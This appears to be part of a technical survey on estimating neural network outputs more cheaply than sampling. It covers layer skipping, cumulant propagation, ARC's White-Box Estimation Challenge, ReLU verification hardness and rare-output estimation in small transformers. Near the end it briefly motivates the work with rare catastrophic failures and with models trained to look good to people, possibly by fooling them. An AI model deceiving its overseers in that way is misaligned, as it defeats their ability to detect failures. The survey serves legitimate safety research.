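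The hard network's weights encode a list of strings and do not come from training. Saha and colleagues ask whether faster methods exist for particular distributions of inputs. Their theorem, like the time hierarchy theorem, ignores constant factors. It also does not cover the case where someone studies one model's weights in advance, because it assumes the program receives the weights and the prompt together.

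The output must also be nearly exact. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, each slot can be off by at most one millionth, while its correct value can be as high as twice the number of heads. Someone who only wants the most probable next token needs much less precision.

For short prompts, most of the work is multiplying by the weights, which the theorem does not cover. A method that works for any weights has to read all of them, because changing a single one could change the answer. For one token, that means reading 8 billion weights to avoid 16 billion operations, so such a method can save little. But a trained model's weights are not arbitrary, and it may be possible to leave many of them out.

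### Leaving out layers

Researchers have tested this by leaving out layers of trained models and measuring how much accuracy falls. In early exit, the model stops at an intermediate layer and uses that layer's output to pick the next token. In layer skipping, it can also leave out layers in the middle, often different ones for each token.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested early exit under favorable conditions. They gave their program the final layer's output in advance, and it stopped at the first intermediate layer whose scores for the possible next tokens were similar enough to the final ones. They then searched for the setting that skipped the most layers while losing at most about 5 percentage points of accuracy. They used 100 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set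 of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 41% → 38% | 2.13% | 21% → 17% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 54% → 52% | 0.04% | 37% → 33% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 76% → 73% | 0.18% | 85% → 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 41% → 39% | 0.62% | 54% → 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 74% → 69% | 4.48% | 61% → 57% |

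These savings are very small, and most of the newer models allow smaller savings than Llama2-7B, which dates from 2023. This fits the argument that better training leaves fewer layers doing avoidable work. Wei and colleagues also compared versions of Pythia-12B saved at different points in training and found that its middle layers became less similar to the final layer as training went on. However, larger models usually seemed better suited to early exit than smaller ones from the same family. The stopping rule may also have been too strict, since a program that stopped as soon as the most probable token was settled might have skipped more layers.

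Savings are larger when developers add trained parts to help the model skip layers. *River-LLM* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with an added exit layer could in theory run 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K with a 6 percent drop in accuracy. This figure assumes that it takes no time to decide when to stop or to recover the keys and values that later tokens need from the skipped layers.

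In practice, the overhead of skipping layers can exceed the time saved. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) tested FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B with small added networks that decide which layers each token can skip. FlexiDepth skips 8 of the 32 layers on average, yet it generated text 15 to 21 percent more slowly than the original model in a standard program. Deciding which layers to skip takes time, and when a computer processes several requests together, it must run every layer that any of them needs.

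Da and colleagues then built a system that groups tokens that need the same layer. On GSM8K, it completed 11.3 percent more requests per second than a standard system running the original model when both were overloaded. Just below full load, the average time to answer a request fell by 36.8 percent, but much of that improvement came from shorter queues, so the computation saved was much less than that.

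The loss of accuracy depended on the task. Accuracy fell from 77.6 to 74.0 percent on GSM8K and by 8.4 percentage points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It did not fall on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage of text. Da and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to skip layers, which cut the average response time on GSM8K by 6.6 percent but lowered accuracy from 80.4 to 75.9 percent.

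Choosing which layers to skip separately for each token seems to matter. *SkipGPT* (2025) reports that when a method called ShortGPT permanently removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on seven tests of common sense and basic science fell from 68.7 to 55.9 percent. Random guessing would score about 36 percent. The comparison with FlexiDepth is rough because the model and tests differ, but it suggests that many of the layers a model can skip for some tokens are needed for others.

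Accuracy also doesn't show how well the shortened model predicts the original. On GSM8K, the original Llama-3-8B got 22.4 percent of the questions wrong, and the shortened model, which skips layers, got 26.0 percent wrong. If the shortened model gets every question wrong that the original does, exactly one of the two is right on 3.6 percent of the questions. If they never get the same question wrong, exactly one is right on 48.4 percent.

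## Estimating a random network's average output from its weights

It can be possible to estimate a network's average output over many inputs without running it, even if the only way to find its output for a single input is to run it. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. For some networks, a calculation from the weights gives a more accurate estimate with much less computation. Most of the evidence concerns networks with random weights, which networks normally have when training starts.

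### From one neuron to two layers

The simplest example is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the neuron's average output, we multiply z by the height of the curve and integrate from 0 to infinity. The result is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

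We could also draw values of z at random, apply the ReLU and average the results. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.584, so 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many draws, while the formula gives as many digits as we want.

More generally, if z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

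The formula stops being exact in the second layer. Suppose two of these neurons have independent inputs, and a third neuron subtracts the second output from the first and applies the ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it were Gaussian, the third neuron's average output would be √0.682 × 0.399, or about 0.329. The true value is 1/(2√π), about 0.282, so the Gaussian approximation is 17 percent too high. One time in four, both of the first neurons output 0 and the difference is exactly 0, which practically never happens with a Gaussian variable.

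The approximation improves as the first layer gets wider, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. If the last neuron adds the outputs of 128 neurons and subtracts those of 128 others, the Gaussian estimate is only about 0.04 percent too high. Sampling would need roughly 14 million draws to be as accurate. But in a deeper network, the neurons in a layer share their inputs and are not independent, so an accurate method also has to track how they vary together.

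### Mean-field theory

Researchers had already used the near-Gaussian behavior of wide layers to study deep random networks, in an approach called mean-field theory. In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues found that if the weights in such a network are large enough, two almost identical inputs produce activations that differ more with each layer, which is chaos in the sense described earlier.

The similarity between the two sets of activations is still easy to predict. In a very wide network, once the overall size of the activations has settled, the similarity after a layer depends only on the similarity before it. A function of one number therefore describes how the similarity changes from layer to layer, whatever the individual weights are.

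In ReLU networks with the usual starting weights, if two inputs produce lists of activations at an angle θ, their similarity is cos θ, and their similarity after the next layer is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. Two unrelated inputs start with a similarity of 0, which rises to 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 after one, two and three layers. These networks are not chaotic, since they make different inputs more alike.

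Mean-field theory describes the average over all possible random weights, so it gives the same estimate whichever weights a network has. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses the sign of the output, so the average over all networks is zero. But each output of a particular network has its own average over inputs. With one hidden layer and the usual starting weights, this average is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. We have to use that network's weights to estimate it.

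### Cumulant propagation

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a method for estimating the average of each output of a random multilayer perceptron (MLP), given its weights. MLPs have the layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions described earlier, but no attention. In the MLPs studied, every layer has n neurons and every weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n. The average is over inputs made up of n independent standard Gaussian numbers.

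The method tracks a few statistics of each layer's activations, called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is, both for single neurons and for groups of two or three. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian.

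The second-order version works as follows:

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input, and covariances of 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. If W is the weight matrix, the means μ become Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. For each neuron, treat the input to the ReLU as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance of the output with formulas like the one above.
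4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first has a positive input and by the probability that the second does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, then multiply by the last weight matrix and read off the means.

The approximation in step 4 works well when correlations are small, and at width 256 they are typically around 1/16. For two neurons whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 1/16, the rule gives an output covariance of 1/16 × ½ × ½, or 0.0156, and the exact value is 0.0159.

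The same rule would badly underestimate a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, giving 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25 instead of the true 0.341. This gap doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, because a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, at every order, as step 3 does for variances. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the width increased.

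Higher-order versions also track cumulants from the third order up to a chosen order K. Multiplying by the weights is still exact. For the ReLU, Wu and colleagues expand the function in Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian variables, and add up the larger contributions from combinations of polynomials and cumulants. In the example with two neurons and a third that takes their difference, the third-order cumulant is zero. Including the fourth-order one lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, about a third of the way to the true 0.282. In a wide layer, where the Gaussian approximation is already close, the same correction removes most of the remaining error.

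### Why it takes less work than sampling

One run of an n-wide network takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε², so its total work is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method needs work proportional to only n/ε². For a network 1,000 neurons wide, that is a thousand times less work, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². The error is averaged over random weights, so the method could still fail on unusual networks.

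The third-order version shows where the saving comes from. Its mean squared error is proportional to 1/n³. A full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, about 17 million at width 256, and updating it directly takes about n⁴ operations. But the table is a sum of simpler parts, and the method can store each part as products of smaller tables with about n² entries, which reduces the work to about n³ operations. To reach the same error, sampling would need n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ in total. The general theorem guarantees a smaller saving because the required accuracy may fall between two orders, and the method must then use the higher one.

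The method saves work only when the alternative is to run the network many times. At width 256, even the second-order version takes as many operations as several hundred runs, so it is no use for predicting a single output. It also doesn't reduce the serial depth, because it goes through the layers one at a time, while sampling can run all its inputs in parallel.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs and treating the averages as the true values. At width 256, the better versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, in some cases with four hidden layers, they reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the floating-point operations (FLOPs). The advantage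 held for compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

These comparisons count FLOPs as if the code calculated each set of symmetric entries in a table only once. The existing code repeats those calculations, and it spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run inefficiently. It is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, though it was still faster for networks with two hidden layers.

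The estimates can also replace sampling in training, because they are smooth functions of the weights and gradient descent can optimize them. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. It learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the method is accurate for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

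### Rare events

Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage over sampling when the average is a small probability. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling 5,695 runs of the network, which took about as many FLOPs.

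Suppose an event's true probability is one in a million. In 5,695 runs, the event has a 99.4 percent chance of never happening, in which case the estimate is zero. If it happens once, the estimate is about 176 times too high. For probabilities below one in 5,695, sampling has a larger mean squared error than always guessing zero.

Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, around one in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower, and beyond that no method did much better than guessing zero. The second-best method used the 5,695 runs only to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the last neuron's input, then calculated the probability from these. Part of cumulant propagation's advantage therefore comes from extrapolating from the shape of the whole distribution,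 and part from estimating that shape more accurately.

The extrapolation works if a few low-order cumulants determine how often extreme values occur. That assumption is reasonable for wide random networks, but ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to matter much more in trained ones.

### Errors that accumulate with depth

Cumulant propagation gets less accurate as layers are added, whereas sampling with a given number of runs is equally accurate at every depth, relative to how much the output varies. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), a participant's write-up from a contest that ARC organized, attributes this to accumulating errors. With the usual starting weights, an error in a neuron's estimated mean passes to the next layer at roughly its original size, and each layer adds a new error.

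For a network with L hidden layers of width n, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of the Kth-order version is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly fit this. Going from 4 to 32 hidden layers would then multiply the third-order version's error by as much as 8³, or 512. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions already did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can increase the error. Wu and colleagues believe a method without this dependence on depth exists but have not found one.

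### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC then set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions. The contest opened in late May 2026. Participants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program can use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. ARC regards random networks as a first step toward trained ones.

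A program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, and lower scores are better. Any share below 10 percent counts as 10 percent. Doubling the number of samples halves the error and doubles the computation, so plain sampling gets the same score whether it uses a fifth of the budget or all of it. A lower score therefore means a program uses its computation more efficiently.

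After a warm-up round, Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and allowed enough FLOPs for about 65,000 runs of each. Their depth-to-width ratio was 1/8, compared with 1/64 for the four-layer networks in ARC's own test, so the conjectured bound on the third-order version's error was 512 times as high.

ARC's method did badly on these networks. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the third-order version's gain fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. These gains are presumably over a simpler analytic method, not sampling. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* measured the third-order version's error at depth 32 as about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, more than a hundred times the error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ from plain sampling with the full budget.

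The best published methods were improved forms of sampling. Several participants used the fact that doubling the input of one of these networks doubles its output, so the average over the input's length can be calculated exactly and only the input's direction has to be sampled. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, arranged so evenly that they give the exact average of every polynomial of degree five or less. This reduced the error to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Faster matrix multiplication also reduced the computation needed, and together these changes made the score 4.2 times better than plain sampling's.

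According to the census, Kellen Heraty proved that for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs, averaged with nonnegative weights, can do more than about 0.02 percent better than this approach. To do much better with the same number of runs, a program would need to give some inputs negative weights in the average or adapt its choices to the particular network.

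Other participants combined sampling with an analytic estimate. The program in *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* runs the network on 6,000 random inputs and compares their average activations at layer 6 with an analytic estimate, which is still accurate that early. The difference shows how unrepresentative the sample is, and the program uses it to correct the average at layer 32. A later layer would reveal more about the final output, but the analytic estimate would be less accurate there. The program scored about 2.2 times better than plain sampling.

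Programs that avoided running the network did worse. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a coauthor, describes a system trained to carry means, covariances and part of the third-order cumulants through all 32 layers. The census gives its error as 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 23 times that of plain sampling with the full budget. When Pepper gave the program the true means and covariances at every layer, the error fell only to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, so at this depth the missing higher-order information matters even when the means and covariances are exact.

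pscamillo (2026), in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, found that second-order propagation consistently overestimates the final averages, as the Gaussian approximation did in the example with two neurons. Multiplying every estimate by 0.992 cut the error to about a third, according to the census. This matched the accuracy of the third-order version at this depth with one five-hundredth of the computation, though nobody has derived 0.992 from theory.

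| Phase 1 method | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fixed set of directions (skye_nygaard) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sampling corrected at layer 6 (*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation*) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned propagation without sampling (Pepper) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Leading entry on August 18, method unpublished | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

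The census is weaker evidence because a language model helped digest the write-ups and the leaders had published nothing. One participant counted 864 graded submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public description. Two entries at the top of the board had errors lower than any published technique could explain, and both disappeared after a final rescore. The entry that then took first place had an error about a fifth that of the fixed sets of directions. If it is legitimate, it probably uses information about each network that the published methods do not.

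The organizers' account, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), supports the census's main point that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. It also reports that the organizers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive.

According to the census, a participant called jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling across different widths and depths. Both methods used the same number of FLOPs, which allowed about 512 sampling runs at width 256. The depth at which sampling caught up with the analytic method rose from less than 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. For the Phase 1 networks, the two methods were about equal. The analytic method was thus competitive when computation was limited, but sampling keeps improving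 with more runs, while a fixed-order analytic method can't use the extra computation.

### Wider and shallower networks in Phase 2

Phase 2, which closed to submissions on October 17, 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. Their depth-to-width ratio was 1/64, the same as in ARC's four-layer test. The budget was again enough for about 65,000 runs.

On these networks, third-order cumulant propagation was far better than sampling. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo described an entry that ranked about tenth in September. Claude wrote the code under the participant's direction. The entry used a quarter of the budget, and its error was about 56 times lower than plain sampling would have with the full budget, so its score was more than 200 times better.

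| Phase 2 method | Share of budget | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100% | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ARC's second-order propagation | 2.4% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third-order propagation (504aldo) | 25% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Leading entries on September 10 | 15–16% | 1.7–2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Even the second-order method, which ARC supplied as a starting point, had about 1/13 of the error that sampling would have had with the same number of FLOPs.

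ARC's third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo had to reduce its computation. Each ReLU layer makes the distribution less Gaussian in its own way, and the algorithm carries each layer's contribution forward separately. 504aldo found that after several layers a contribution lies mostly in a few hundred of the 1,024 possible directions, so the program can store it more compactly. It still needs the older contributions, because a version that kept only those from the four most recent layers had an error of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, close to that of plain sampling.

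Another change roughly halved the error without adding computation. Tracking all the fourth-order cumulants took too much computation, so 504aldo replaced most of them with a multiple of the covariances, using one number per layer. These numbers were fitted to eight example networks, and it is not known why the substitution works. Another participant found that the proportionality failed in deeper layers, but had measured a different quantity from 504aldo. 504aldo's main evidence is that using the approximation instead of the longer calculation raised the final error only from 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.23 × 10⁻⁸.

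504aldo couldn't explain how the leading entries achieved lower errors with less computation. They used about as much computation as 504aldo's program would have used without the older contributions, yet they were more accurate than the full program. 504aldo guessed that they represent the distribution in an entirely different way. The September leaderboard was provisional, because the prizes depend on scores on networks that participants have not seen.

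## Estimating what a trained network does across many inputs

The best estimates for random networks rely on the weights having no particular pattern, but training gives them one. Questions about trained networks also tend to concern every possible input, such as whether the network ever does a certain thing, or how often. We can find the output for one input by running the network once, but a network that takes 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs, which is too many to try.

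### Whether any input produces a given output

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most theorists think is impossible.

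The proof translates satisfiability, the problem described earlier, into a question about a network. Each input is a variable with the value 0 or 1, and each condition names three variables and a value for each. For every condition, the network computes three numbers, q₁, q₂ and q₃, which are 1 where the variable has the named value and 0 where it doesn't. (If the named value is 0, q is 1 minus the variable.) A ReLU then helps to compute

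y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If two of the three variables have their named values, y is 1 − max(0, −1) = 1. If none do, y is 1 − max(0, 1) = 0. The network adds up the y's, so if there are 50 conditions, it outputs 50 exactly when the input meets all of them. Running the network once checks one choice of values, but deciding whether any input gives 50 means solving the satisfiability problem.

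The original proof had a gap, because a network also accepts fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three q's always add up to 1.5 and every y is 1, even when no choice of zeros and ones meets all the conditions. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such inputs, but as written these neurons failed to exclude 0.5. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this and another flaw. They also proved that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Faster algorithms for satisfiability, like those of October 2026, don't change this unless they run in polynomial time.

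Counting the inputs that produce a given output is at least as hard as checking whether any exist. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) showed that computing the exact count is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. They also gave a randomized method that approximates the count with much less computation.

### Verifying networks in practice

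These are worst-case results, and the hard networks have weights that encode a list of conditions. A trained network may be much easier to analyze.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once we fix which of them pass their inputs on and which output zero, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming answers the question quickly. But there are about a million combinations to try with 20 ReLUs, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ with 300.

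Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype system that advises drones on avoiding collisions. Reluplex puts off splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases for as long as it can, and it never has to split most of them. It proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a certain range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. This took 52,080 case splits, an average of 1,240 per network. Reluplex also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. But some attempted proofs ran out of time, including one that a network never advises a strong turn when the other aircraft is far above or below.

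Verifiers now work on more varied networks. The benchmark networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) range from about 100 weights to 138 million, though many of the questions are narrow. In one benchmark, the verifier has to prove that a small vision transformer classifies an image the same way when each of its 3,072 color values changes by at most 1/255 of the full range. For ordinary digital images, this allows up to three values per color, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. One proof therefore covers more images than anyone could run through the network, but they all look almost identical to the original.

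### The matching sampling principle

A verifier returns yes or no. If a network sometimes fails, we also want to know how often, and we usually estimate that by sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling over random instances of that architecture. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

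If sampling uses 10,000 runs, the mechanistic estimator has to be at least as accurate in about the time those runs take. It may do worse on some networks if it does better on others.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untried inputs behave like tried ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme example. In it, a rough calculation from the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for those hundred inputs and keeps 0 for the rest, so if there are a million possible inputs, it puts the average at 0.0001.

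That looks unreasonable, and it is badly wrong if the network does always output 1. ARC responds that such a regularity must have a cause in the weights, and that the estimator should receive a description of this cause, called advice, as additional input. Random networks seem to need no advice, because nothing selected their weights. Training selects weights for what they do, so a trained network's behavior can differ greatly from what a calculation designed for random weights would predict.

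Suppose a network takes 100 bits, a simple calculation puts its average output at 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Suppose also that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that the network happens to output 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. An estimator given the advice that the other 90 bits don't matter can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average. An estimate from 1,024 random samples would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points.

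The advice could also state the average, which would make the principle trivial. ARC therefore divides the input into two parts, chooses the first at random, and asks for the average over the second. The advice can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights, so it can't include a separate average for every possible first part.

The principle remains a conjecture, and ARC has made only partial progress on trained networks. Cumulant propagation may not work on them, because training can make the high-order cumulants it drops too large to ignore. In 2025 ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. It approximated the network by a polynomial and used the polynomial's coefficients as advice. This turns the average into an infinite sum, which ARC could add up adequately only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with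 the input.

### A failure that requires three conditions

ARC wants these estimates mainly for failures too rare to find by sampling. In its example, a program checks a model's output and labels it catastrophic if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, independently of the others, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each from about a million runs, 3 million in total, and multiply the results.

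These figures are only orders of magnitude. In a million runs, a one-in-a-million event has a 37 percent chance of never happening, which would make the estimated product zero. A hundred million runs for each condition would typically bring the product within about 17 percent of the true value, and would still take a tiny fraction of the work that sampling needs.

The more serious difficulty is that runs can't show whether the conditions are independent. If the third condition held whenever the first two did, a catastrophe would be a million times more likely than under independence. But the first two hold together only once in 10¹² runs, so a few million runs would almost certainly include no case where they do. Evidence for independence has to come from how the network computes the three conditions.

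ARC does not expect real networks to have such simple structure. It thinks a full explanation of a network could be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable, so it wants an algorithm rather than a person to use the explanation.

### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimation methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They built inputs by drawing tokens independently from one of eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text, and estimated how often the model would give a particular next token the highest score. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times per source. The methods could use only about 65,000 runs, in which most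 of these tokens would never get the highest score.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution, in which the model outputs the target token more often, and then correct for the change. If an input that produces the target token is a thousand times more likely than it was originally, it counts as a thousandth of a hit. ITGIS adjusts the probabilities at each position in the input separately. MHIS changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

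The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary runs. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the vector from which the model computes its scores and splits it into two parts. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every run, which turns 65,000 vectors into about 4.3 billion. The estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent.

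Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages over the eight sources:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
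| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. MHIS overtook ITGIS in the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. None of the methods was very accurate. A method would score 1.48 if all its estimates were nearly four times too low. When Wu and Hilton used many more runs for QLD, it improved but remained less accurate than importance sampling, so its independence assumption must cause much of its error.

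Even so, they wanted better methods of the second kind, because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that trigger the output. Such inputs can be impractical to find even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a particular result, but if we treat the result as random, we can immediately estimate its probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

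The ranking also depends on the choice of score. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a score that stays finite at zero and needs no adjustment. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

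Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the model's final vectors, samples from it, and keeps the samples in which the target token is closest to being the model's top prediction. It then makes varied copies of these and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If one sample in ten passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method scored better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

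Some of the measured error comes from the reference values. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value is typically off by about half. A bigger limitation is that both studies covered only networks with up to four layers, inputs made of independent tokens, and a single token of output. Wu and Hilton point out that developers could filter out one unwanted token, whereas the worrying behaviors involve long texts or actions.

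Real prompts also follow no known formula. ARC would use samples to learn what users ask, but not how the model responds. It reasons that training has optimized the model to look good to people, possibly by fooling them, while nothing has optimized real prompts this way.

### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) built *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks, to see how fully it could explain them. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and combine each one with a few values stored from the previous step.

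The smallest of these has ten weights and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. Its final stored values are max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁). For the numbers 3 and 1, these are 0 and 2, which shows that the second number is smaller.

The trained version does nearly the same thing, but for some inputs it compares slightly different multiples of the two numbers. The multiples differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

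The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases to check. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

ARC has only partly explained a network of 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. It worked out approximately what five of the 16 neurons do. One of them, for example, stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. But most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate out in this way, and the errors in the approximations add up. Checking every case is also impractical, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC could not use its partial explanation to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy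 that is competitive with sampling. It poses this as an open challenge and says that a solution for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough.

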